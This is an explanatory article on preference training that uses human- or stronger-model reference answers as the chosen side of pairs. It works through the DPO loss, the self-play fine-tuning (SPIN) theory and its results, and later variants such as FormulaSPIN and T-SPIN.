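# Reference answers from humans or stronger models as the preferred side of training pairs

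## Pairs in which a given answer is assumed to win

A language model is a neural network trained first to predict text from a very large collection, then in later stages to answer requests in the way people want. Preference training, one family of later-stage methods, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt. It makes the model more likely to produce the chosen answer in each pair and less likely to produce the rejected one. Usually the model writes both answers, and a person or another model then decides which is better.

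Some methods assume that one answer in a pair is better without comparing the two. They take the chosen answer, called the reference answer, from a human or a stronger model, and the rejected answer from the model in training. The model in training is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and for most purposes it can be treated as a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt.

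### The Southampton pair

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) includes an example with a prompt about the most popular form of transport among commuters in Southampton. The answer in the dataset opens with a disclaimer about having no current data, then lists buses as historically the most popular and mentions the city's good trains and taxis. The policy, a model with 7 billion parameters, instead answered that 55% of commuters travel by car, 23% use public transport, 12% cycle and 10% walk.

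To build pairs for self-play fine-tuning, Chen and colleagues take a dataset of prompts with answers, have the policy answer each prompt as well, and store the prompt with both answers in a fixed order. They label the dataset's answer "chosen" and the policy's answer "rejected" without comparing them, so the labels would be the same whatever the policy wrote. They did this for 50,000 prompts in the first round. They remark that the percentages in one pair may be hallucinations (fluent inventions), but that observation played no part in making the pair.

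The dialogues in this dataset came from OpenAI's API, so the reference answer about Southampton comes from a stronger model, although the paper describes the supplied answers as human data. This is common, and little in the method depends on whether a human or a model wrote the answers.

### What imitation leaves out

The dataset exists for a simpler purpose. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the policy learns to reproduce given answers token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Write π for the policy's probabilities, x for the prompt, and y for a given answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. The SFT loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

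−log π(y | x) = −( log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + log π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + … )

Each term in the loss measures the probability the policy assigns to the next token of the given answer, conditioned on that answer's earlier tokens. The average loss over the dataset is smallest when the policy's distribution over answers matches the one that produced the data.

This sum includes nothing that the policy writes itself. SFT on the Southampton answer makes a reply that begins "55%" slightly less likely, because it raises the probability of the reference answer's first token and probabilities add up to one. But once the policy has begun with a percentage, it is continuing a text that isn't in the training data, and SFT hasn't specifically trained it not to invent another figure. Chen and colleagues start from this situation, with a policy that had already gone through SFT but whose answers were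 still worse than the dataset's. They call this difference a persistent quality gap, and they expected more SFT to be useless or even harmful.

Training on these pairs penalizes the policy's own mistakes. Anyone who has done SFT already has the prompts and reference answers, so the only new data needed is the rejected answer, which takes one generation from the policy. This costs far less than collecting preference labels from people or a strong model.

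Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, list this practice among the simple heuristics for labelling preference data. One of their examples is Intel's public dataset orca_dpo_pairs, in which GPT-4 wrote the chosen answers and a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model wrote the rejected ones. The dataset is closely related to this practice but not an exact case of it, because the rejected answers stay the same whichever model a developer trains.

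### The loss

To learn from pairs one needs a rule that connects "this answer won" to a number the policy can improve. Most methods borrow the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives every answer a score r, the reward, and sets the probability that answer y⁺ beats answer y⁻ at

P(y⁺ beats y⁻ | x) = exp r(x, y⁺) / ( exp r(x, y⁺) + exp r(x, y⁻) ) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

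where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 4 gives about 0.98. Only the difference counts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, draws the consequence that a loss built on this model can rank two answers but cannot show whether either is any good. The book's definition of a preference dataset is also relaxed about where the rejected answer comes from: the same policy, an earlier checkpoint, a deliberately adversarial generator, human writers. So pairs with an assumed winner fit the standard machinery without any change to it.

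The older way to use such pairs has two steps. A separate network, the reward model, learns r from the comparisons, and reinforcement learning then pushes the policy towards high reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate network. Their method, DPO, begins from the same goal as the older one: maximise the expected reward, minus β times a penalty (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) for moving away from a fixed copy of the policy as it stood before preference training. Call this copy the frozen starting model and write its probabilities as π₀. The best possible policy for that goal has a known form,

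π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, far too large to compute. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so it cancels when one takes the difference that Bradley–Terry needs. What remains is the margin,

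m = β log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) )

and the DPO loss for the pair is −log σ(m). Computing it takes four numbers, the log-probabilities of the two answers under the policy and under the frozen starting model. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, notes that one can work out the frozen model's two in advance for the whole dataset.

Papers on DPO call the frozen starting model the "reference model" or "reference policy" and write it π_ref. The loss uses this model only as the baseline for measuring change, and the name is unrelated to reference answers.

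The gradient of the loss, which sets the direction and size of each training step, is

−β · σ(−m) · ( ∇ log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x) )

Training moves against the gradient, so the bracket raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor σ(−m) weights the pair. At the start, the policy and the frozen starting model are identical, so every margin is 0 and every pair has a weight of 0.5. At a margin of 4, the weight is about 0.02, so a pair that the policy has already learned to put in the right order has almost no further influence.

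Many small shifts in token probability can add up to a margin of 4. With β = 0.1 and two answers of 100 tokens each, the two log-ratios must differ by 40. This happens if the policy makes each token of the chosen answer about 22% more probable and each token of the rejected answer about 18% less probable.

The loss also depends only on the gap between the two answers. Lambert notes that, in practice, the probabilities of both answers often fall, with the rejected one falling further. Putting a reference answer on the chosen side is therefore weaker than training the policy to imitate it, because the loss can fall even as the policy becomes less likely to write the reference answer.

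These pairs also differ from those in the standard procedure of Rafailov and colleagues, in which the frozen starting model writes both answers and people label them. An answer is on-policy if the current policy wrote it, and off-policy if it came from a person, another model or an old dataset. A reference answer is off-policy from the start. The rejected answer is on-policy when the policy has just written it, but it becomes off-policy as training changes the policy, unless the developer samples a new one.

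Off-policy answers can contain things the policy would almost never write, so sampling from the policy and labelling the results would not find them. But Lambert reports that a common explanation for DPO's lower ceiling, compared with methods that sample during training, is that its answers come from earlier or other models. Rafailov and colleagues saw a similar problem in reused public datasets. If the model that wrote the answers is not available, they first train on the chosen answers alone and use the result as the frozen starting model, which reduces the mismatch between that model and the one that wrote the answers. Doing SFT on the reference answers before building pairs from them has much the same effect.

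### Other places for a reference answer

A reference answer can also serve as a positive example for a discriminator, instead of as the chosen side of a pair. The discriminator is a classifier that learns to tell reference answers from the policy's. The policy then trains on its own answers, with the discriminator's score as the reward, and doesn't have to raise the probability of the reference text. The discriminator's labels are correct because they record only which source each answer came from. The assumption that reference answers are better comes in only when the score is used as a reward.

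A judge can also use the reference answer to compare two other answers. In an audit for *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), human annotators saw the correct answer beside two anonymous responses. They could prefer either response, call a tie, or mark both as bad. They judged correctness first, and considered length, fluency and formatting only when the responses were otherwise equal. A language model can also act as a reference-guided judge. The judge still has to decide between the two answers and may call a tie, which is impossible when the winner is assumed.

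### What the label takes for granted

The assumed label rests on two claims, and the Southampton pair is a fair test of both. The first is that the reference answer is better. The Walk Wheel Cycle Trust, a British charity, surveyed residents of the Southampton region in 2025 and found that 47% travelled by car, van or motorcycle on five or more days a week. The same share walked or wheeled that often, and only 10% used public transport. The survey covers all travel and not just commuting, so it isn't conclusive, but buses are unlikely to be the most common way to commute. The policy should not have invented percentages, but it put cars first, which is probably closer to the truth than the reference answer. Training on this pair may well teach the policy to be more careful with figures, but it will also push it towards answering buses instead of cars.

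The other claim is that quality separates the two answers. Since the label follows the source, the DPO loss on these pairs is the loss of a classifier that sorts answers by author, and a policy can lower it by learning any regular difference between the authors. Such a difference is a superficial cue if it reveals the source without making the answer better. Wang and colleagues give length, bullet points, emojis and stock apologies as examples of features that models can learn from preference data instead of the intended lesson. In the Southampton pair, the obvious candidate is the opening disclaimer. A policy could learn to begin with one and still invent figures. Two answers by the same model share most of their habits, so when a human chooses between them, the policy has fewer superficial cues to exploit.

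Under Bradley–Terry, an answer that is certain to win needs an infinite lead in reward, and here the reference answer is always labelled the winner. If the policy can recognise an answer's source from some cue, it can keep lowering the loss by widening the margin, because the loss has no finite minimum. As the margin grows, the pair's weight in the gradient shrinks. Once the cue has brought a pair to a margin of 4, that weight is only 0.02, so the policy can learn little about quality from the pair. This raises the question of when a difference in style lets the policy learn who wrote an answer instead of what makes it good.

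The reference answer can also stop being the better one during training, because the policy improves while the reference answers stay the same. Suppose the reference answer is better in nine pairs out of ten when training begins. One label in ten is then wrong, which most training can tolerate. Once the figure drops to five in ten, the label carries no information about which answer is better but still identifies the author perfectly, so style is the main thing left to learn. Below five in ten, most pairs favour the worse answer. The weight does not protect against this. If the policy has learned enough from other pairs to favour its own answer in a mislabelled one, the margin there is negative, and the weight increases as the margin becomes more negative, reaching 0.98 at a margin of −4.

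## Self-play fine-tuning: a dataset's answers against the model's own

If a developer makes the pairs only once, the rejected answers go out of date as soon as training changes the model. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), from Chen and colleagues, therefore works in rounds. In each round, the latest model writes new rejected answers, while the dataset's answers stay the same. Chen and colleagues also derived mathematically what each round would produce if training were perfect. Readers can use this result to see the effect of assuming that the dataset's answers are better before they look at any benchmark.

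### One model on both sides of a game

Chen and colleagues derive their loss from a game with two players. The main player gives each answer a score f(x, y), which should be high for answers from the dataset and low for answers from the latest model. The opponent writes answers meant to score as highly as the dataset's. In SPIN, both players are the same language model, taken from successive rounds, whereas generative adversarial networks use two separate networks.

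Write p for the distribution that the dataset's answers come from, and π_t for the model after t rounds. The main player's score should make the average of

ℓ( f(x, y) − f(x, y′) ), where ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)),

as small as possible, with y a dataset answer and y′ an answer from π_t. This ℓ equals −log σ(z), the loss that DPO uses. Chen and colleagues considered using the plain difference in scores instead, but training could then reduce the loss for ever by driving the scores of the model's answers towards minus infinity. The logistic version can't go below zero, and it flattens out as the gap grows.

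To find the best possible score, take two answers a and b to the same prompt. The dataset supplies a and the model supplies b with probability p(a)·π_t(b), and the opposite happens with probability p(b)·π_t(a). The average loss over these two cases is smallest when f(a) − f(b) is the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second. This holds for every pair of answers if

f(x, y) = log( p(y | x) / π_t(y | x) ),

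plus any term that depends only on the prompt. So the ideal main player measures how much more often an answer comes from the dataset than from the model. Quality doesn't enter into it.

The opponent's turn is a familiar problem. It looks for the model π whose answers have the highest average score, minus λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from π_t. This is the goal from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO, with f as the reward and λ in place of β, and the solution has the same form:

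π(y | x) ∝ π_t(y | x) · exp( f(x, y) / λ )

The sign ∝ means "equal after rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one".

One could train the two players in turn, but Chen and colleagues found a way to avoid that. They allow the main player only scores of the form λ log( π(y | x) / π_t(y | x) ), where π is itself a language model. Putting such a score into the opponent's solution cancels the logarithm against the exponential and leaves π. The language model inside the best main player is therefore already the best opponent, and a single training run does both jobs. Its loss for each pair is

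ℓ( λ log( π(y | x) / π_t(y | x) ) − λ log( π(y′ | x) / π_t(y′ | x) ) )

This is the DPO loss with the dataset's answer chosen and the model's answer rejected. The main practical difference is that standard DPO measures change against one frozen starting model, while SPIN uses a fresh copy of the policy made at the start of every round. Chen and colleagues add that ℓ could be any of several convex, decreasing functions, and that SPIN resembles DPO only when ℓ is the logistic function.

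### What a perfect round would do

Chen and colleagues prove two results about this loss. Theorem 5.2 assumes that ℓ is convex and decreasing, with a negative slope at zero, and that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces p exactly. Under those assumptions:

- if π_t = p, then π_t minimises the loss for every λ ≥ 0;
- if π_t ≠ p, then there is some λ for which π_t does not minimise it.

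A model has nothing more to learn from SPIN once it produces each answer as often as the dataset does. Until then, it can still lower the loss with a suitable λ.

The proof of the first half uses a symmetry. When the model matches the dataset, the pair with a chosen and b rejected is as common as the reverse. Any margin in favour of a then lowers the loss on half of these pairs and, because ℓ is convex, raises it at least as much on the other half. To prove the second half, Chen and colleagues move the model towards p and show that, for small λ, the loss falls at a rate set by the sum of the divergences between p and π_t in both directions, which is positive unless the two distributions are the same.

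SFT has the same ideal end point, since its loss is also smallest at p. The two methods also start each round in the same direction. At that point the policy equals π_t, and the average of ∇ log π_t(y′) over the model's own answers is zero because probabilities add up to one. The rejected answers therefore drop out of the average gradient, leaving the SFT gradient times λ/2. Once the policy has moved, the rejected answers' gradients no longer cancel, and they push the policy further away from answers that π_t tended to write. So if SPIN helps where more SFT doesn't, the reason must lie in what happens after those first steps, not in a different target.

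Theorem 5.4 gives the exact result of a round with the logistic loss. It assumes that training finds the global minimum and that a language model can represent the answer:

π_(t+1)(y | x) ∝ π_t(y | x) · ( p(y | x) / π_t(y | x) )^(1/λ)

Each update multiplies an answer's probability by a power of the ratio of the dataset's probability to the model's. The parameter λ sets the power, and a larger λ makes the update smaller.

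Suppose the prompt about commuting in Southampton had only three possible answers: buses, trains and cars. The dataset gives them with probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the model with probabilities (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). The ratios of dataset probability to model probability are then 3, 1 and 0.2.

With λ = 1, the power is 1. Multiplying 0.2 by 3, 0.3 by 1 and 0.5 by 0.2 gives (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), so the model matches the dataset after one round. With λ = 2, the power is one half, so the multipliers are the square roots of the ratios, 1.73, 1 and 0.45. The products are 0.346, 0.300 and 0.224, and dividing them by their sum, 0.870, gives about (0.40, 0.34, 0.26), which is only part of the way to the dataset's distribution.

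Suppose that cars is the best answer, as it probably is in Southampton. The model was giving it half the time, and a round of SPIN cuts that to a tenth with λ = 1 or about a quarter with λ = 2. This happens because cars is the rejected answer, against a different chosen one, in 45% of pairs (0.5 × 0.9), and the chosen answer, against a different rejected one, in only 5% (0.1 × 0.5). The calculation would be the same if cars were the worst of the three answers. On any prompt where the model does better than the dataset, a perfect round of SPIN undoes the advantage.

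### The value of λ in the experiments

In the appendix that lists their settings, Chen and colleagues write β for this parameter. They set it to 0.1 for the first three rounds and raised it to 5.0 for the fourth. The powers in Theorem 5.4 are then 10 and 0.2. For the three answers, a perfect round would give:

| | Buses | Trains | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Model before the round | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
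| After a round with λ = 5 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| After a round with λ = 2 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| After a round with λ = 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| After a round with λ = 0.1 | 0.99997 | 0.00003 | about 4 in a trillion |

At λ = 0.1, the model overshoots the dataset's frequencies so far that an answer appearing six times in ten in the dataset becomes practically the only one the model gives.

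The same arithmetic applies to style. Suppose 30% of the dataset's answers open with a disclaimer, 20% of the model's do, and the two sources differ in no other way. SFT at its optimum would bring the model to 30%, while a perfect round of SPIN at λ = 0.1 would bring it to about 98%. Any λ below 1 gives a power above 1, so SPIN overshoots the dataset's frequency for any feature on which the dataset and the model differ, which is worse than plain imitation when the feature is superficial.

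More rounds wouldn't correct it either. Taking logarithms in Theorem 5.4 shows that each perfect round multiplies the model's deviation from the dataset, log( π_t / p ), by 1 − 1/λ (again up to a term that depends only on the prompt). The deviation shrinks only if λ is above one half. At λ = 0.1, the value Chen and colleagues mostly used, the factor is −9, so each round overshoots the dataset's distribution and lands nine times as far away on the other side. They nevertheless take the theorem to confirm that SPIN naturally converges to that distribution. At λ = 5 the factor is 0.8, and the deviation shrinks by a fifth per round, which fits their remark that a larger λ makes training more stable near the end.

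Real rounds are far from perfect, which probably kept the experiments from failing. Each prompt had one dataset answer instead of a whole distribution, and each round made two passes over the pairs at a low learning rate, so training stopped well short of the minimum. The formula therefore predicts the direction in which the pairs push the model better than it predicts how far the model will move. Still, a λ of 0.1 does very little to prevent exaggeration, and how much occurs depends on when the developer stops training.

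### Results on a 7-billion-parameter model

The experiments date from around the start of 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest. Chen and colleagues began with zephyr-7b-sft-full, a version of the open model Mistral-7B that Hugging Face had trained with SFT on the UltraChat200k dataset. They took their prompts from the same dataset, using only the opening exchange of each conversation. The first round used 50,000 pairs, and each later round used 50,000 new pairs plus the 50,000 created for the previous round. The four rounds took about 36 hours on a machine with eight A100 GPUs, including about six hours to generate the model's answers.

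The chosen answers came from a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) describe UltraChat200k in *ZEPHYR* as a selection from about 1.5 million dialogues that GPT-3.5-Turbo generated. The report on the full collection, *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (2023), cites a belief that language models often annotate better than people. Chen and colleagues are right that SPIN needs no judgments from a stronger model during training, but a stronger model had already written the reference answers.

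They measured the results mainly with the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six benchmarks run by Hugging Face at the time. The table includes three of them: GSM8K (school mathematics), TruthfulQA (resistance to common falsehoods) and MMLU (knowledge across many subjects). It also includes MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations from 1 to 10. The last row shows a model trained with SFT on the same dataset, then with ordinary DPO.

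| | Average of six | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before SPIN | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 | 60.92 | 5.94 |
| Round 1 | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 60.03 | 6.46 |
| Round 2 | 62.12 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 59.34 | 6.65 |
| Round 3 | 62.97 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 59.93 | 6.78 |
| Round 4 | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 | 59.99 | – |
| DPO instead of SPIN | 61.31 | 33.43 | 55.19 | 58.52 | – |

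The average rose by 2.66 points in the first round, 1.32 in the second, 0.85 in the third and 0.19 in the fourth. GSM8K and TruthfulQA account for more than three quarters of the total gain, while MMLU fell slightly. By contrast, another pass of SFT over UltraChat200k lowered the average from 58.14 to 57.23, although it used four times as many prompts as the first round of SPIN. This is good evidence that the rejected answers contributed to the gain, because the model had already trained on the reference answers.

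Chen and colleagues read the shrinking gains as a sign that the model had reached a limit, but their settings make this hard to tell. They cut the learning rate to a fifth for the third and fourth rounds, and made λ fifty times as large for the fourth. Both changes make the training steps smaller, so some slowdown would be expected even if the model had plenty left to learn.

The DPO model used for comparison was trained on UltraFeedback, which has about 62,000 pairs in the version used. Four models answered each prompt, and GPT-4 rated the answers. The highest-rated answer was the chosen one, and the rejected answer was picked at random from the other three. SPIN came close to the DPO model's average score after one round and passed it after two, without any new data. SPIN did less well on MT-Bench, where its best score was 6.78, while Tunstall and colleagues report 7.34 for Zephyr-7B, their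 DPO model. GPT-4 both rated the DPO training data and graded the benchmark, which may have helped Zephyr, but the gap is two thirds as large as SPIN's whole gain on the benchmark.

Combining the two methods also helps. When Chen and colleagues applied DPO with the UltraFeedback pairs after the fourth round of SPIN, the average score rose from 63.16 to 64.05, and the TruthfulQA score rose by about five points. The judged comparisons evidently contained something that the reference answers did not.

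Chen and colleagues also tested whether the rounds are necessary by training on the first round's pairs for more passes. Scores improved mostly in the first two passes, then stayed roughly level and never reached those of the second round. This fits the idea that rejected answers lose their value once the policy has stopped writing them. But the second round also had twice as many pairs and a new baseline, which could explain some of the difference.

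### Reruns and a version for images

Theorem 5.4 concerns a model that trains only against its latest predecessor. Chen and colleagues also included the previous round's pairs in their experiments, so from the second round on, the rejected answers came from two earlier models. In *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters. They trained Gemma-2b, a smaller model, with a variant of SPIN that also kept the policy a little closer to its starting point. With rejected answers from the latest model alone, the leaderboard average hardly changed over three rounds (46.63, 46.57, 46.69). With answers from the latest two models, it rose from 46.65 to 47.60. Including the older model's answers, which the theorem leaves out, seems to explain most of the progress after the first round, at least for this model.

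SPIN's gains have been smaller elsewhere. In *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) ran two rounds of SPIN on zephyr-7b-sft-full, and the average score rose from 59.48 to 60.32 and then 61.02. That is a gain of about 1.5 points, compared with nearly 4 for Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) after two rounds. On the much smaller Pythia-1.4b, the average rose from 37.27 to 37.35 and then fell to 37.18. The two teams' scores are not strictly comparable because they measured some benchmarks differently. Their starting models may also have differed, since Chen, Deng and colleagues warn in the notes to their published code that Hugging Face replaced zephyr-7b-sft-full after their experiments. Other researchers found that SPIN can become unstable as the model's answers approach the dataset's. In *SPACE*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) reran SPIN and found that performance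 peaked in the third round and then declined.

Li and colleagues developed an algorithm from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover a reward from examples of good behaviour, and found that SPIN is the special case in which the model writes a single batch of answers per training run. Writing fresh answers five times as often, for the same amount of training, raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 60.32 to 60.71, but the advantage disappeared over a run twice as long (61.02 against 61.03). They also claim less about where training ends up, showing that the algorithm converges but saying it is unclear what the policy converges to.

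*Self-Play Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024), written by a team that included four of the method's five original authors, extends it to image generators. A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise in many small steps, and many sequences of steps can lead to the same image, so its probability can't be computed directly. Yuan and colleagues apply the game to whole sequences of steps, which breaks the loss into terms they can calculate. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on only the winning images from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of human choices between images. By the second round, the model outperformed one trained with a form of DPO on both winners and losers. By the third, its images beat the original model's 79.8% of the time on PickScore, an automatic measure of human preference, and 88.4% of the time on a measure of aesthetic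 quality. The winning images had each won at least one comparison, but against other images rather than those of the model in training.

### Disclaimers and lower-case towns

Chen and colleagues print a few of the model's answers from different rounds, which show what it learned more directly than the benchmarks do. One prompt asks whether two addresses in Bonn are the same place and includes a text that implies they are not. The model answered incorrectly before SPIN and after the first round, then correctly after the second and third. The reference answer was correct, and the model moved towards it in substance.

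The answer about Southampton changed in a less welcome way. After one round of SPIN, the model no longer gave percentages. It first said that it had no access to the latest statistics, then named public transport as the most popular choice and mentioned cars at the end. It also wrote "southampton" with a small s, as the reference answer does, although it had capitalized the name before SPIN.

A model can learn to repeat a disclaimer without learning the caution it expresses, as a prompt about economic growth in the town of Horsham shows. The reference answer opens with a disclaimer that it has no access to recent data, then suggests looking up official statistics. After the third round, the model's answer also opened with a disclaimer about recent data, but it went on to forecast growth of 2.3% a year for "horsham" and 2.8% for the region, citing a 2019 report by the accountancy firm PwC.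 The model had also picked up the habit of writing names in lower case.

Both habits are known quirks of UltraChat. When Tunstall and colleagues first trained a model on the full collection, it made capitalization errors and began answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when someone asked how to clean a car. To make UltraChat200k, they corrected the capitals in about 5% of the data and filtered out many of the unwanted openings. Some of these flaws evidently remained, since in the two printed examples the model capitalized correctly after SFT on the cleaned data but not after one round of SPIN on the same data.

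A power above 1 would produce this, but a few examples can't establish it. Chen and colleagues chose them to illustrate improvement and did not count how often lower-case names or disclaimers appear in the dataset and in each round's answers. Such a count would be a simple test, because the frequencies in the answers should level off at the dataset's if SPIN only imitates and rise above them if it exaggerates.

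### A ceiling at the dataset's level

In the abstract, Chen and colleagues suggest that self-play could bring models to human-level performance without expert opponents. In their closing discussion, however, they note that training converges only when the model's distribution matches the dataset's, and that a fixed target "inherently imposes a ceiling on the performance" of the model. They suggest getting past this ceiling with a target that changes during training.

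In these experiments the ceiling was GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers, not human ones, and the model probably never got near it. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 7.94 on MT-Bench in the comparison by Tunstall and colleagues, more than a point above SPIN's best. The version that wrote UltraChat may have been weaker than the one they tested, and its answers there may not have been its best, but a gap of that size suggests that the reference answers were still better than the model's on most prompts when training ended. The favourable results therefore come from the conditions in which the assumed label is most often right. They are weak evidence of what SPIN would do to a model that equals or surpasses its dataset.

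The update in Theorem 5.4 makes a model worse where it is already better than its dataset, as it did with the correct answer about cars. "Ceiling" may therefore also be too mild a word for the theory, since it implies only a limit on improvement. The update applies to each prompt separately, so a model that is worse than its dataset on average can still get worse on the prompts where it was better.

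Later versions of SPIN have mostly kept the fixed target. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026), a revision meant to make SPIN more stable, lists the fixed dataset among its limitations. Chendong Wang and Chenyang Zhao followed the suggestion of a moving target in verl's *Recipe* (2025), an implementation for an open-source training library. Their program has the model write several answers to a mathematics problem, ranks them by a fixed rule, and pairs a better one with a worse one. The chosen answers can then improve along with the model, but they are no longer reference answers, and the method works only where a rule or a reward model can identify the better answer.

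## Two revisions of self-play for when the gap closes

SPIN's training pairs are most useful while the model's answers are clearly worse than the dataset's. As the model improves, the two answers in a pair become harder to tell apart and the training signal weakens. Two revisions of SPIN, both from largely the same team at Nanjing University and Alibaba, try to deal with this. T-SPIN, from *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, adds answers from the initial model as a further point of comparison. SPACE scores the dataset's answers and the model's answers separately, instead of by their difference. Both papers attribute SPIN's instability to its loss becoming constant. That explanation is right for some pairs but probably not for the ones in their experiments.

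### Identical texts and matching distributions

If the model's answer y′ is identical to the dataset's answer y, the two log-ratios in SPIN's loss cancel, so the margin is 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69, whatever the policy. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* concludes that any policy is optimal and that training becomes unstable. Any policy is optimal for such a pair, but a constant loss has zero gradient, so the pair doesn't change the model and the remaining pairs determine its updates.

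A model can also match the dataset's distribution without copying its answers. In the Southampton example, if the dataset and the model both answer buses, trains and cars with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, two answers drawn independently, one from each, will still differ 54% of the time. The loss on these pairs is not constant, but Chen and colleagues proved that the current model already minimizes the average loss, so the average gradient there is zero.

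However, training uses batches, and a batch rarely prefers buses over trains exactly as often as the reverse. The gradient from two different answers is no smaller when both come from the same distribution. Averaging over 64 pairs reduces the typical random gradient to an eighth of a single pair's, but doesn't remove it. Each prompt also has only one dataset answer, so a second pass over the data repeats the same accidental preferences. The model can keep lowering its training loss by memorizing which answers came from the dataset, without learning anything that holds for new prompts.

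A model almost never reproduces a long reference answer exactly. If it gives every token of a 100-token answer a probability of 0.8, its chance of generating the whole answer is about one in five billion. Spreadsheet formulas are short enough that exact matches happen often. In *FormulaSPIN*, Xie (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write formulas from requests in plain language. Depending on the round, 71% to 76% of the formulas it generated for training were identical to the reference. With plain SPIN, the share of exact matches on the test set peaked at 71.9% and fell to 70.6% over the next two rounds.

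Xie mainly blames rejected formulas that were correct. About 12% of the model's formulas differed from the reference but gave the same result, such as A1+A2+A3+A4+A5 in place of SUM(A1:A5). Pairs in which the model's formula is identical to the reference have no gradient, so these correct alternatives made up 44% of the pairs with a gradient in the first round and 51% in the last. The assumption that the reference is better was also wrong fairly often. When Xie built pairs for a comparison with DPO and had GPT-4.1 choose between formulas with equal results, the model's formula was preferred in 28.8% of all pairs.

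FormulaSPIN runs each formula first. It drops identical pairs and formulas that fail to run, and assigns at most a quarter of the normal weight to pairs whose rejected formula produces the correct result. This raised exact matches from 70.6% with plain SPIN to 74.9%, and correct results from 82.4% to 87.1%. Setting that reduced weight to zero gave 70.1% exact matches and 86.9% correct results. Penalizing correct formulas therefore mostly taught the model to write formulas the way the dataset does, since it raised correct results by only 0.2 points.

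### An anchor from the initial model

T-SPIN uses three answers to each prompt: the dataset's answer y, a fresh answer y′ from the latest model, and an answer y₀ that the initial model wrote before training began. Its loss is

ℓ( α log π(y | x) − α log π(y′ | x) ) + w · ℓ( α log π(y′ | x) − α log π(y₀ | x) )

where ℓ is again the logistic loss. The experiments use α = 1, with w = 0 in the first round, when y′ and y₀ come from the same model, and w = 0.1 afterwards. Even if y′ becomes identical to y, the term with y₀ still has a gradient, because the initial model's answers stay fixed.

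The loss no longer contains the frozen starting model π_t. In SPIN, π_t entered the loss through the opponent's penalty for moving away from it. That penalty rewards entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over different answers, and favours answers that are likely under π_t. T-SPIN keeps only the entropy reward, multiplied by α, so the opponent's best policy is proportional to exp( c(x, y) / α ), where c is the main player's score. Choosing c = α log π makes the main player and the best opponent the same model, as in SPIN, and gives the loss above.

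This changes where training leads. The main player's best score is still log( p / π_t ), and the score is now α log π, so without the anchor term a perfect round would give

π_(t+1)(y | x) ∝ ( p(y | x) / π_t(y | x) )^(1/α)

With α = 1, a model that answers buses, trains and cars with probabilities (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) would go to (0.71, 0.24, 0.05) in one round, return to where it started in the next, and keep alternating forever. A model that already matched the dataset would start giving all three answers equally often, so T-SPIN loses SPIN's guarantee for such a model. The anchor term doesn't restore the guarantee, because its gradient never vanishes and so also pushes a model away from the dataset's distribution once the model reaches it.

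Real training stops far short of the minimum and behaves more sensibly than the formula suggests. The log-probabilities of two long answers can easily differ by 10 or more. With α = 1, a difference that large puts the pair's weight close to 1 when the dataset's answer is less likely than the model's, and close to 0 when it is more likely. So training mostly raises the probability of the dataset's answer relative to the model's until their order changes, after which the pair has little further effect.

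The main experiment started from zephyr-7b-sft-full, with 50,000 prompts from UltraChat200k. These are average scores over ten benchmarks:

| | SPIN | T-SPIN | T-SPIN without the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.56 | 38.56 | 38.56 |
| Round 1 | 40.07 | 39.75 | 39.75 |
| Round 2 | 39.84 | 42.56 | 39.45 |
| Round 3 | 41.14 | 42.79 | 41.63 |
| Round 4 | 40.92 | 43.23 | 41.64 |
| Round 5 | 40.62 | 43.47 | 41.79 |

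T-SPIN improves in every round and ends almost three points above SPIN. Two benchmarks, GSM8K and IFEval, account for 88% of its total gain. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words, and the model's score on it rose from 2.76 to 31.08.

The anchor added 3.1 points in the second round, but the gain shrank to 1.7 by the fifth. If the anchor worked by replacing a signal that had faded, we would expect the gain to grow. A simpler explanation is that rejected answers from more than one model help, as Alami and colleagues found for SPIN itself.

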